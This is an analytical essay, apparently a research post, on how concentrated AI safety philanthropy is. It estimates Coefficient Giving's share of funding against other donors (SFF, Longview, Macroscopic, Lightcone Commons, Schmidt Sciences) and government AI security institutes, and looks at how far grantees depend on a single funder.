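The $75 million in the second 2024 row consists of SFF's total, McAleese's $4 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, and $30 million for Longview, which advises large donors. The $30 million is a maximum, because Longview directed over $60 million in 2025 and described that as more than double its 2024 total. The row includes nothing for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, or for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund that was already making grants. If those two gave as much in 2024 as in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share in 2024 was 58%. So its share either stayed the same or rose between 2024 and 2025.

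McAleese's 57% for 2023 covers three funds and the bulletin's 54% for 2026 covers thirteen, so the similar percentages don't show that little has changed. Among McAleese's three funds, Coefficient Giving's share kept rising and reached 91% in 2025. The lower figures come from adding other donors. Some of these are not new (Longview dates from 2018 and Macroscopic from 2019), so part of the apparent diversification may just be better record-keeping.

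### How firm the 2026 fall is

In the bulletin, the other funders' total rises by about $695 million between 2025 and 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $560 million of that increase, or about four-fifths. None of their 2026 figures is a record of grants made.

The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is the least certain. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of these grants. Inside Philanthropy reported in late September that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, which also cover curing diseases and supporting civil society. To reach $250 million for AI safety alone, the foundation would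 have to commit a lot in the last quarter, or the total would have to include approved grants it has not yet paid.

Longview expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025 but no longer states a target. Macroscopic plans to give at most $100 million, and it also supports animal welfare and work on reason and democracy. Astralis, which concentrates on Europe and Asia, had mobilised over $60 million by August and hoped for about $100 million by the end of the year. The bulletin gives no 2025 figure for Astralis, although it had deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $20 million of that fell in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share that year was 66% instead of 69%, which makes the fall in its share slightly smaller.

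| Assumption about 2026 | Other funders | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|
| The bulletin's figures | $852M | 54% |
| Longview moves $350M | $1,002M | 50% |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives $130M | $732M | 58% |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | $602M | 62% |
| Longview stays at $60M | $712M | 58% |
| Longview stays at $60M and the OpenAI Foundation gives $130M | $592M | 63% |
| The same, with Macroscopic at $30M and Astralis at $60M | $482M | 67% |

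The fall from 2025 almost disappears on the most cautious assumptions, but these are probably too cautious, since several of the donors have clearly grown. However, expected AI safety money has failed to arrive before. In late 2024, the forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* mentioned the Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, as one of the new donors starting to make larger grants. The fund had announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to the bulletin, this money seems not to have materialised, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

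Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is also a forecast. If it commits $800 million and the other funders meet the bulletin's expectations, its share drops to 48%. But given its August total, a shortfall that large looks less likely than one among the other funders.

Double counting, by contrast, makes the share look too low. Moskovitz became SFF's second funder in 2026 and is supplying $29 million of its $63 million main round. He also offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, which runs grant rounds for several donors at once. If this money is separate from Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, counting the two together raises the share from 54% to 56%. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, got $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving the year before, so some of its $11 million may have come from there. Removing all $11 million changes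 the share by less than half a point.

Open Philanthropy's money had also passed through intermediaries earlier. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* records that in June 2024 Open Philanthropy gave the research nonprofit FAR.AI $12 million to regrant to other researchers. An organisation that received some of that $12 million might count FAR.AI as a second source of support. These sums make little difference to the annual totals.

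### Why the years don't join cleanly

The main difficulty is that funders report commitments, which can cover several years or shrink after they are announced. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* describes a grant of $2.4 million for several alignment projects. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists what appears to be the same grant at $680,000 and notes that the amount changed in September 2025. If so, a 2024 total based on the original announcements would overcount this grant by $1.72 million.

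Multi-year grants matter more because they are much bigger. Coefficient Giving has approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. It has also renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, with $68 million over three years. Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $58 million a year instead of $138 million at once. If other funders mostly make one-year grants, Coefficient Giving's share of what organisations spend in 2026 is lower than 54%, and its share of spending in 2027 and 2028 will be higher than its share of new commitments in those years.

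Its public database also lags far behind. At the start of November 2026, the two relevant funds listed $287 million for the year, against $409 million for 2025, so a reader who relied on the database would think that AI giving had dropped. It omitted the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, as well as the Redwood grant and a $10 million grant for an institute to bring mathematicians into the field. Adding those brings the 2026 total to about $527 million. Totals for past years also change. One fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

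The figures also depend on what counts as AI safety. Berger reports that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, well under half of its AI total in each year. Security, training and support for new organisations make up much of the rest. McAleese meant to count research, so a stricter definition, rather than missed grants, may explain part of why his 2024 figure is lower.

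Investments will make it even harder to separate AI safety funding from funding for other causes. Coefficient Giving has started investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) to avoid having a financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect. AMF says these investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The same investment can then count both as AI safety funding and as funding for malaria nets, with the second amount depending on what the shares turn out to be worth.

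Another estimate suggests that the rows above omit much of the funding. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be only 22–37% of that, yet the article describes the organisation and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. It doesn't list the other donors included in the estimate.

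Manifund, the platform that publishes the bulletin, also runs Trace, a database of more than 800 funders that might eventually show whether the share fell. But Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the database's cause labels and that totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses. Coefficient Giving's share in any one year is therefore much less certain than the direction of change among the donors who can be counted.

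### Adding companies and governments

McAleese estimated that four AI companies together spent about $32 million on safety in 2023, with a range of $19–54 million. He multiplied the probable size of each safety team by typical salaries and doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. He added $11 million for academic research, mostly from a US National Science Foundation programme that Open Philanthropy partly funded, and about $2 million from small donors. Including these amounts lowers Open Philanthropy's 2023 share from 57% to 37%. The British government's new taskforce had a budget of £100 million for more than one year. Counting all of it in 2023 would lower the share to about 18%.

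No comparable figure for company spending exists for 2026. In 2023, Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety spending, including spending by companies and governments, was 37%. Its share would be the same in 2026 if companies and governments together spent about $870 million on top of the bulletin's total, and lower if they spent more.

At McAleese's cost of up to $600,000 per employee, $870 million would pay for about 1,450 safety staff. He thought the four companies had between 25 and 95 in 2023. Pay has gone up since then. Berger said some recruits could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company, so $2 million each may be closer for senior people. At that cost, it would take about 435 staff to reach $870 million, a small number for companies of this size. Nvidia has separately promised computing power worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for British research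 on the safety and security of AI agents.

The wider share has therefore probably fallen since 2023, although the evidence is much weaker than for private donors. The wider share is also less relevant to the allegation. A charity can't apply for the salary budget of a company's safety team, so this money does little to make it less dependent on its main funder, though it does give the charity's staff the option of leaving for better-paid jobs.

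### Who chooses where the money goes

Outside donors also pay for grants that Coefficient Giving's staff choose. According to Berger, money from these donors more than doubled in a year, to over $200 million across all causes in 2025, while total giving grew by over 50%. The staff's influence was therefore growing faster than the founding couple's contribution. The partnerships team, which works with outside donors, grew from two people to ten.

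No public figures show how much of the $200 million in outside money went to AI, or whether the $351 million already includes it. If outside donors supplied a fifth of the AI money, as they did of the organisation's total giving, Good Ventures provided about 55% of the private total in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's staff chose how to spend 69%. The staff's share would be 78% if all $200 million went to AI and came on top of the $351 million, but that is very unlikely because some of the outside money went to other projects, such as reducing lead exposure.

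In October 2025 the organisation was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer such donors opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in the field. Some of these opportunities, such as conservative groups working on AI policy, are ones Good Ventures has turned down for its own reasons. Donors who take this advice make the funding more diverse, but the same staff still judge which projects are worth supporting.

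Moskovitz also funds some grants on the advice of people outside Coefficient Giving. SFF relied on twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and Lightcone Commons has its own evaluators. Longview is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving describes it as advising donors independently, and Longview makes its own recommendations, but Open Philanthropy pays for its advisers through a general support grant of nearly $16 million made in October 2024.

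Staff numbers give another rough measure of who makes the decisions. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety grants, including a portion of its operations and communications staff. That is 54% of the total of about 140 across all thirteen funders, the same as its expected share of the money. The total excludes the part-time recommenders at SFF and Lightcone Commons, who together advise on over $100 million.

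Coefficient Giving's share of funding decisions probably held steady or rose in 2025. It will probably fall in 2026, but by less than its share of the money. Money that other donors give on its advice widens the gap between the two shares, and nobody publishes how much of that money goes to AI.

### How much grantees depend on one funder

A funder's share of the field can fall without any grantee becoming more independent. Suppose one funder covers 80% of the budgets of ten organisations, and new donors then pay for ten other organisations of the same size. The first funder's share of the field drops to 40%, but the original ten have as much reason as before to worry about what it thinks. Some of the newer money does go to different recipients. Astralis looks for neglected work in Europe and Asia, and BlueDot mostly supports individuals and new projects.

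Coefficient Giving reports that many of the leading grantees want more independence and try to get only a minority of their funding from any single source, and that this can act as an implicit match. If a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Outside donations then reduce the group's dependence but also raise Coefficient Giving's spending, which is one reason its overall share might stay high even when grantees are diversifying their funding.

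A list of funders can be misleading when, like FAR.AI's, it omits how much each one gave. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, founded in 2022, that does technical research and runs workshops for the field. Its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) said it had secured the money in 2025 and named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum. The announcement credited this "diverse funding base" with helping maintain FAR.AI's independence.

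The grant records give a different impression. Longterm Wiki, which compiles them, lists 2025 grants to FAR.AI of $6.7 million for fieldbuilding in April and about $29 million for safety research and fieldbuilding in September. Neither entry includes a donor's name, but both titles follow the pattern of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to FAR.AI.

It is also hard to see who else could have given $29 million. SFF's grant for 2025 was $919,000, most of it from a matching pledge. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to AI safety that year across 27 projects. The Frontier Model Forum's fund has had little more than $10 million for all its grantees since 2023. CSET is a research centre that has itself received money from Coefficient Giving.

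So the $29 million almost certainly came from Coefficient Giving. If each of the other four funders gave $1 million, which is more than SFF gave, Coefficient Giving supplied 88% of the total, or 90% if it also made the April grant. FAR.AI has five funders, but without Coefficient Giving it would lose about nine-tenths of this money.

Not every grantee is in this position. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, and the $25.6 million grant is 36% of that. Coefficient Giving has since given BlueDot more money to take over a career grants programme, which may raise that share, but BlueDot seems to have several other substantial backers.

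Grantees now have a better chance of finding another majority funder, which is the monopsony post's test. In 2025, only three other funders in the bulletin moved as much money in the whole year as FAR.AI apparently got from one grant. By the bulletin's expectations, seven will do so in 2026, but only two of them, SFF and Lightcone Commons, take general applications. The others mostly find grantees themselves, so an organisation that fell out with Coefficient Giving would usually have to wait for one of them to approach it.

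The grants that such an organisation would need to replace are getting bigger. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026, and that it has encouraged its strongest grantees to propose larger budgets. Epoch AI's renewal is more than double its support over the previous four years. Resolution's $160 million is more than SFF and Lightcone Commons together expect to distribute to all their grantees this year.

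## Private funders beyond Open Philanthropy, and how independent they are

Most of the other large private funders became interested in AI without money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but nearly all of them belong to the same social circle as its staff. Jaan Tallinn, probably the most important of them, was worried about AI years before Open Philanthropy was. Schmidt Sciences is the closest to an outsider, but it spends far more on other kinds of science than on AI safety.

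Whether a funder belongs to that circle matters mainly for the network explanation. Under the money explanation, a funder who decides separately reduces the dominant funder's influence, even if the two are old friends.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn made his fortune at Skype and became concerned about AI around 2009, after reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose Puerto Rico conference helped change Karnofsky's mind. So any early influence ran from Tallinn's side to Open Philanthropy.

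The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised much of his giving since 2019. Its rounds grew from $2.0 million in the last quarter of 2019 to $19.4 million in 2021, well before ChatGPT came out, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

SFF uses a procedure called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), which lets Tallinn borrow several people's judgement without promising any of them a fixed budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guide for 2026 applicants describe it roughly like this:

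1. An organisation sends in an application, which also counts as a request for a quick "Speculation Grant". People whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has picked approve or refuse these requests. Approval guarantees the organisation a place in the main round. Evaluators can add other applicants but rarely do.
2. The evaluators, called Recommenders, draw a curve for each application they assess. It shows how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the organisation has already received.
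3. The Recommenders argue with each other and adjust their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, which show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. Software combines all the curves, simulates many ways of delegating the money and works out an amount for each organisation.
6. Tallinn makes some final changes.

For example, a Recommender might rank a hardware lab above everything else for its first $200,000, and equal to a policy group after that. The lab would get the first $200,000 she directs, and the two would then share the rest.

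The Recommenders don't have equal influence. Of the twelve who took part in 2025, the three on the Freedom Track, which is about avoiding concentrations of power, directed $14.0 million, although SFF had expected $2–4 million. The three on the Fairness Track, which is about using AI to help disadvantaged people, directed $1.8 million. Tallinn may have trusted the Fairness Recommenders less, or they may have found fewer projects they wanted to fund. His curves partly determine how much each Recommender directs, so a varied panel doesn't guarantee varied grants.

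Several Recommenders come from organisations close to effective altruism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and the blogger Scott Alexander. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was on the 2025 panel. MIRI got $1.6 million in that round, though only $46,000 of it came from Soares's track.

Tallinn has his own priorities, which lean towards restraining AI through speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. In 2024 SFF ran a separate $4.1 million round for safeguards built into computing hardware. Its 2025 grants included $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. Good Ventures has turned down some conservative groups that work on AI policy, so SFF gives such groups an alternative.

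For grantees such as FAR.AI, SFF is more of a supplement to Coefficient Giving's much larger grants.

SFF has tried to bring in more donors. About $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which pay out only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that SFF's Recommenders would make with more money than Tallinn was providing, so that other donors could fund them. This spreads the cost of a project, but a donor who simply follows the list relies on the judgement of Tallinn's Recommenders.

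### Whether SFF narrowed towards AI

About 86% of SFF's 2025 money went to AI. This estimate comes from a forum user who went through the websites of all 89 recommended organisations and assigned each one or two causes. For each cause, the user calculated a minimum from grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it and a maximum from the whole grants of all organisations assigned to it, including those with a second cause. The best guess was the midpoint.

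| Cause | Minimum | Best guess | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2M | $29.4M | $30.6M |
| Biosecurity | $2.3M | $2.6M | $2.9M |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.2M | $0.3M |
| Everything else | $1.3M | $2.1M | $2.9M |

"Everything else" includes fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics. The minimum for biosecurity consists of only two grants, to SecureBio and its SecureDNA project.

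The forum user had no special knowledge of most of these organisations, but expected corrections to move each share by only a few percentage points. This seems reasonable, since even the minimum share for AI is 82% of the money.

The claim that SFF's funding has narrowed toward AI is much weaker. The forum user's impression was that SFF used to give more to nuclear risk, general disaster resilience and research on how to choose causes, and that AI was the largest cause but did not receive a majority of the money. There is no equally careful count for those years. In a rougher tally for 2024, AI received about $15.0 million of $19.4 million, or 77%, so if the funding did narrow, much of the change probably happened before the 2025 round.

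The method may also exaggerate how much SFF changed. It sorted organisations by their work over the previous two years, and many past grantees had recently moved into AI, so the AI share of SFF's grants could have risen even if SFF kept funding the same people. Those grantees may have moved because they found the arguments about AI convincing or because they saw that funding was available, and the totals don't show which.

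SFF announced three extra rounds for 2026, with $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement (technologies for improving people's own bodies and minds). It wanted to reach groups that its earlier rounds might have missed, but it was particularly interested in climate and animal projects that also involved AI. One of its reasons for caring about animals was that how people treat them now might shape how AI systems treat sentient beings later.

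SFF had estimated that all its 2026 rounds together would total $20–40 million, but the main round alone reached $63 million, of which Moskovitz supplied $29 million. That leaves about $34 million from Tallinn, almost exactly what SFF recommended in 2025. SFF's growth in 2026 therefore came almost entirely from Moskovitz, who is also Coefficient Giving's main donor.

This still changes applicants' options, because an organisation that Coefficient Giving's staff rejected could get money from the same fortune through SFF's Recommenders.

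### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons takes this arrangement further. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, and launched the platform in 2026 with software his team had helped develop for SFF. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invited anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join, and planned a funding round every three months. Funders can pick projects themselves, follow the platform's evaluators or bring in their own. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%.

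When two funders want to fund the same project, neither can veto the other's grant, and they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose Tallinn has $10 million and would give a project up to $150,000, while Moskovitz has $5 million and would give it up to $100,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and Tallinn pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so Tallinn pays about $117,000 in total and Moskovitz about $33,000.

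Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first round was:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5M together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund | about $2M |
| Two smaller named donors | about $0.3M together |

Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 60% of this. The other funders had offered roughly $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn's condition required, so Moskovitz's offer may have been what met it. Lightcone Commons has since settled the first round's grants, and by November the platform expected the round to total $45 million, so more money had probably come in.

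The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund aren't very separate either. Caleb Parikh leads both and is also one of the platform's evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund has taken money from Open Philanthropy, and *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports that it also received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF.

Some of the evaluators are familiar too, including Soares, Yudkowsky and Habryka. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, announced in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he is an evaluator. He was an SFF Recommender in 2024 and 2025. Yafah Edelman, another evaluator, is chief strategy officer at Epoch AI, one of Coefficient Giving's larger grantees.

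These funders disagree with each other and with Coefficient Giving about many things, including which projects are good. A researcher with an unfashionable idea for making AI safe probably benefits from having them. But they are much less likely to disagree about whether AI should rank as a top cause, which is the judgement at issue here.

Habryka also wanted to make applying easier. According to comments on his announcement, SFF requires its Recommenders to skim every application in a round, and he planned to drop that rule. He imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, so some projects could receive money without applying again. For a small organisation that wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, this may help more than a new foundation that finds all its own grantees.

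Tallinn and Moskovitz may also have to cut back at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI companies' valuations could reduce funding from SFF, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient Giving together.

### Longview and Macroscopic

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, mostly directs other people's money. It has about 25 staff, roughly half of whom work on AI safety, and they investigate possible grants and recommend them to rich clients. Longview looks for donors who can give at least $1 million a year. It also runs two funds, one for frontier AI and one for "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally.

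Longview's clients choose whether to take its advice, so it is more independent than an intermediary that only passes on grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). But Coefficient Giving gave Longview a grant for its advisers, so a client with no connection to effective altruism may learn about AI safety from someone whose salary comes partly from that grant.

Those clients might well be new to the subject. Longview's published total for AI rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Unless it changed how it counts, it moved about two-thirds of its all-time total in those six months. Some of the increase could be larger gifts from existing clients. Longview doesn't name most of its donors, so outsiders can't tell how many were newly persuaded to fund AI work or what persuaded them.

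Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded Macroscopic, which has also used the names Center for Emerging Risk Research and Polaris Ventures. Vollmer and Althaus had already spent years in effective altruism organisations, so Macroscopic is very close to the movement even though it doesn't take Coefficient Giving's money. It doesn't seek donations, and it makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest.

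Macroscopic's AI grants range from $100,000 to $15 million and focus on preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Its staff of about eight find most grantees themselves and don't reply to most proposals, which limits how useful it is to an organisation looking for a second funder.

Macroscopic also collaborates on Astralis Foundation's open call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, has said that the field needs other donors for roughly this kind of regional work, so the new money seems to fill a gap that Coefficient Giving had identified.

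### Schmidt Sciences, the likeliest outsider

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports many kinds of research. It announced its AI safety programme in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) lists 27 projects on the science of testing and evaluating AI systems. One grantee, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, studies whether attacks that work on one AI model also work on others.

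Schmidt Sciences' reasons partly resemble those of effective altruists. The announcement called AI safety "essential yet underfunded", which more or less matches their criteria of importance and neglectedness. But nearly every foundation thinks its subject is important and short of money, so this doesn't show much influence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* gives the aim as making safety science "an integral part of AI innovation", which is quite different from Tallinn's speed limits and off-switches. Schmidt Sciences seems to want AI to advance and work properly, and to see safety research as part of that.

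The rest of Schmidt Sciences' spending fits this reading. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes the organization's wider AI portfolio as more concerned with the benefits of AI and with speeding up its capabilities. Schmidt Sciences awarded up to $12 million to one cohort of 25 AI2050 fellows, who are asked to imagine a 2050 in which AI has turned out very well. That is more than the whole first round of safety grants. In August 2026 it announced $26 million for turning climate models into action.

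Schmidt Sciences may be giving safety a bigger place in its funding. Its 2026 call offered up to $1 million for narrower projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for large teams (Griffin, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*). Schmidt Sciences has also joined the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute. The project's advisers are the academic computer scientists Kolter, Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, a different group from the panels at SFF and Lightcone Commons.

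Some connections remain. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. FAR.AI takes money from Schmidt Sciences, SFF and Coefficient Giving. Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, alongside Tallinn, Moskovitz and Macroscopic, although he was already very rich from Google.

None of this shows that anyone around Coefficient Giving persuaded the Schmidts, and they probably pass the test of independence. Their case gives the reasons explanation some support, since an outsider with deep technical knowledge decided that AI safety deserved money. It doesn't support the ranking, because an effective altruist who puts AI first makes a much stronger claim than a science foundation that adds a $10 million programme to a long list.

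### Old funders and few converts

The links between each funder and Coefficient Giving look like this:

| Funder | Whose money | In AI safety since | Main link to Coefficient Giving or its circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Tallinn, with Moskovitz from 2026 | 2019 (Tallinn himself earlier) | Moskovitz paid for 46% of the 2026 main round |
| Longview | Private clients | 2018 | Open Philanthropy's grant for its advisers |
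| Macroscopic | Its own assets | 2019 | Founders from effective altruism |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, funds and other donors | 2026 | Moskovitz's money and evaluators from the same circle |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 2025, for its safety programme | A shared grantee, FAR.AI |

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled with fairly little prior knowledge of these funders, describes it as striking how long the big ones, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been around. AI had become far more prominent, but this had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

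Smaller new funders do little to change this. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. It had raised about $30 million in three years, less than Coefficient Giving committed in an average month of 2026.

If the evidence since 2022 would persuade any careful person, one might expect more wealthy outsiders to be funding AI safety by now, so their scarcity is awkward for the reasons explanation. But foundations can take years to enter a new field, and a newly persuaded donor who gives through Longview or Coefficient Giving would not appear as a separate funder. Such a donor might be new to AI safety and still fail the independence test, because people in the circle are advising them.

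The bulletin also covers only funders of AI safety as the field defines it, so it leaves out foundations with other concerns about AI. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), from an initiative led by ten large philanthropies, offers $10 million for community-led work on AI in education, the labour market and the arts, as much as Schmidt Sciences put into its first safety grants. It focuses mainly on who gets a say in how people build and use AI, and none of the three areas is about losing control of advanced systems.

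This roughly fits the network explanation, which predicted that outsiders would worry about different AI problems. But foundations that already cared about workers and schools would tend to ask how AI affects both, whether or not they had looked into the case for catastrophic risk.

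## Government institutes and public research money

Governments spend much less on AI safety than Coefficient Giving does. The institutes of Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia have combined budgets of roughly $100–130 million a year, while Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. But a government taking AI risk seriously without prompting from effective altruists would be useful evidence that the concern doesn't depend on one funder. Britain's government had a lot of prompting in 2023. The US government has probably had less since 2025, although it worries mainly about hackers, weapons and China.

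### What the institutes cost

Britain has by far the largest institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It grew out of a taskforce the government announced in April 2023. The government's 2025 spending plan gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If that covers three or four years, the institute gets £60–80 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million but gives no period.

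The US centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is far smaller. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), lists a budget of $11 million for the centre and a request for $28 million for fiscal 2027. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the centre in 2026 and at least $55 million for NIST's wider AI research.

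A bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

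Australia's institute has even less. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that an independent senator complained about this at a senate hearing. The article gives the British budget as $120 million a year. If those are Australian dollars, that is about £60 million, which suggests that the £240 million covers four years.

| Institute | Budget | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £240M | probably three or four years |
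| Britain, additional | £120M | not stated |
| United States | $11M | fiscal 2026 |
| United States, requested | $28M | fiscal 2027 |
| Canada | C$50M | five years |
| Australia | A$29.9M | four years |

Spending by Japan and the European Union is harder to include. Japan's institute is part of an existing agency. The EU's AI Office mainly supervises the rules on general-purpose AI models, which also cover subjects such as copyright, so its budget would be a poor measure of spending on severe risks.

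These sums mostly fund the institutes' own staff, computing and testing. Like a company's safety budget, they do little for a charity that wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Public grants to outside researchers help more but are smaller and less regular.

### Public grants, some of them with private money

The British institute's main grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend. The government started it in 2025 with £15 million, and other funders then joined. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round totals over £27 million for more than 60 projects, an average of around £450,000 each, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

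The project gave researchers a real alternative to Coefficient Giving, which isn't on its published list of backers. The list includes Canadian and Australian public bodies, but much of it is private, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

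ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, also backs the Alignment Project. In 2024 it set aside £59 million over several years for its own programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme's original idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a mathematical model of the world to check whether another system's actions stayed within agreed safety limits. This approach is unusual in favouring proof over testing, and researchers interested in it could pursue it without applying to Coefficient Giving for funding.

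The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In 2023 the NSF invited proposals for up to $20 million in grants to academics working on systems that learn from data and have to be safe. Its announcements credited all three partners jointly, so Open Philanthropy's exact share is unclear. If it paid half, the government contributed at most $10 million.

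However the funding was split, the programme is poor evidence of diversification. McAleese counted it as academic funding in his estimate of 2023 spending, which made the field look slightly less dependent on Open Philanthropy than it was. The programme is also poor evidence that the foundation chose AI safety unprompted, since a partner's offer to share the cost makes any programme more attractive.

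### From safety to security

Both large institutes began with "safety" in their names and later dropped it. Britain's did so first, in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In his statement to Parliament the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he presented control of these risks as a condition for the prosperity the government hoped to get from AI.

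The British institute kept working on loss of control after it changed its name and added fraud and child abuse to its concerns. The Alignment Project began five months after the name change. In March 2026, the minister Narayan told Parliament that the institute was studying whether AI systems could evade human control, a possibility he said many experts took seriously (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

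The Biden administration created the US centre as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Obernolte's bill would put "Security" in the name. By November 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

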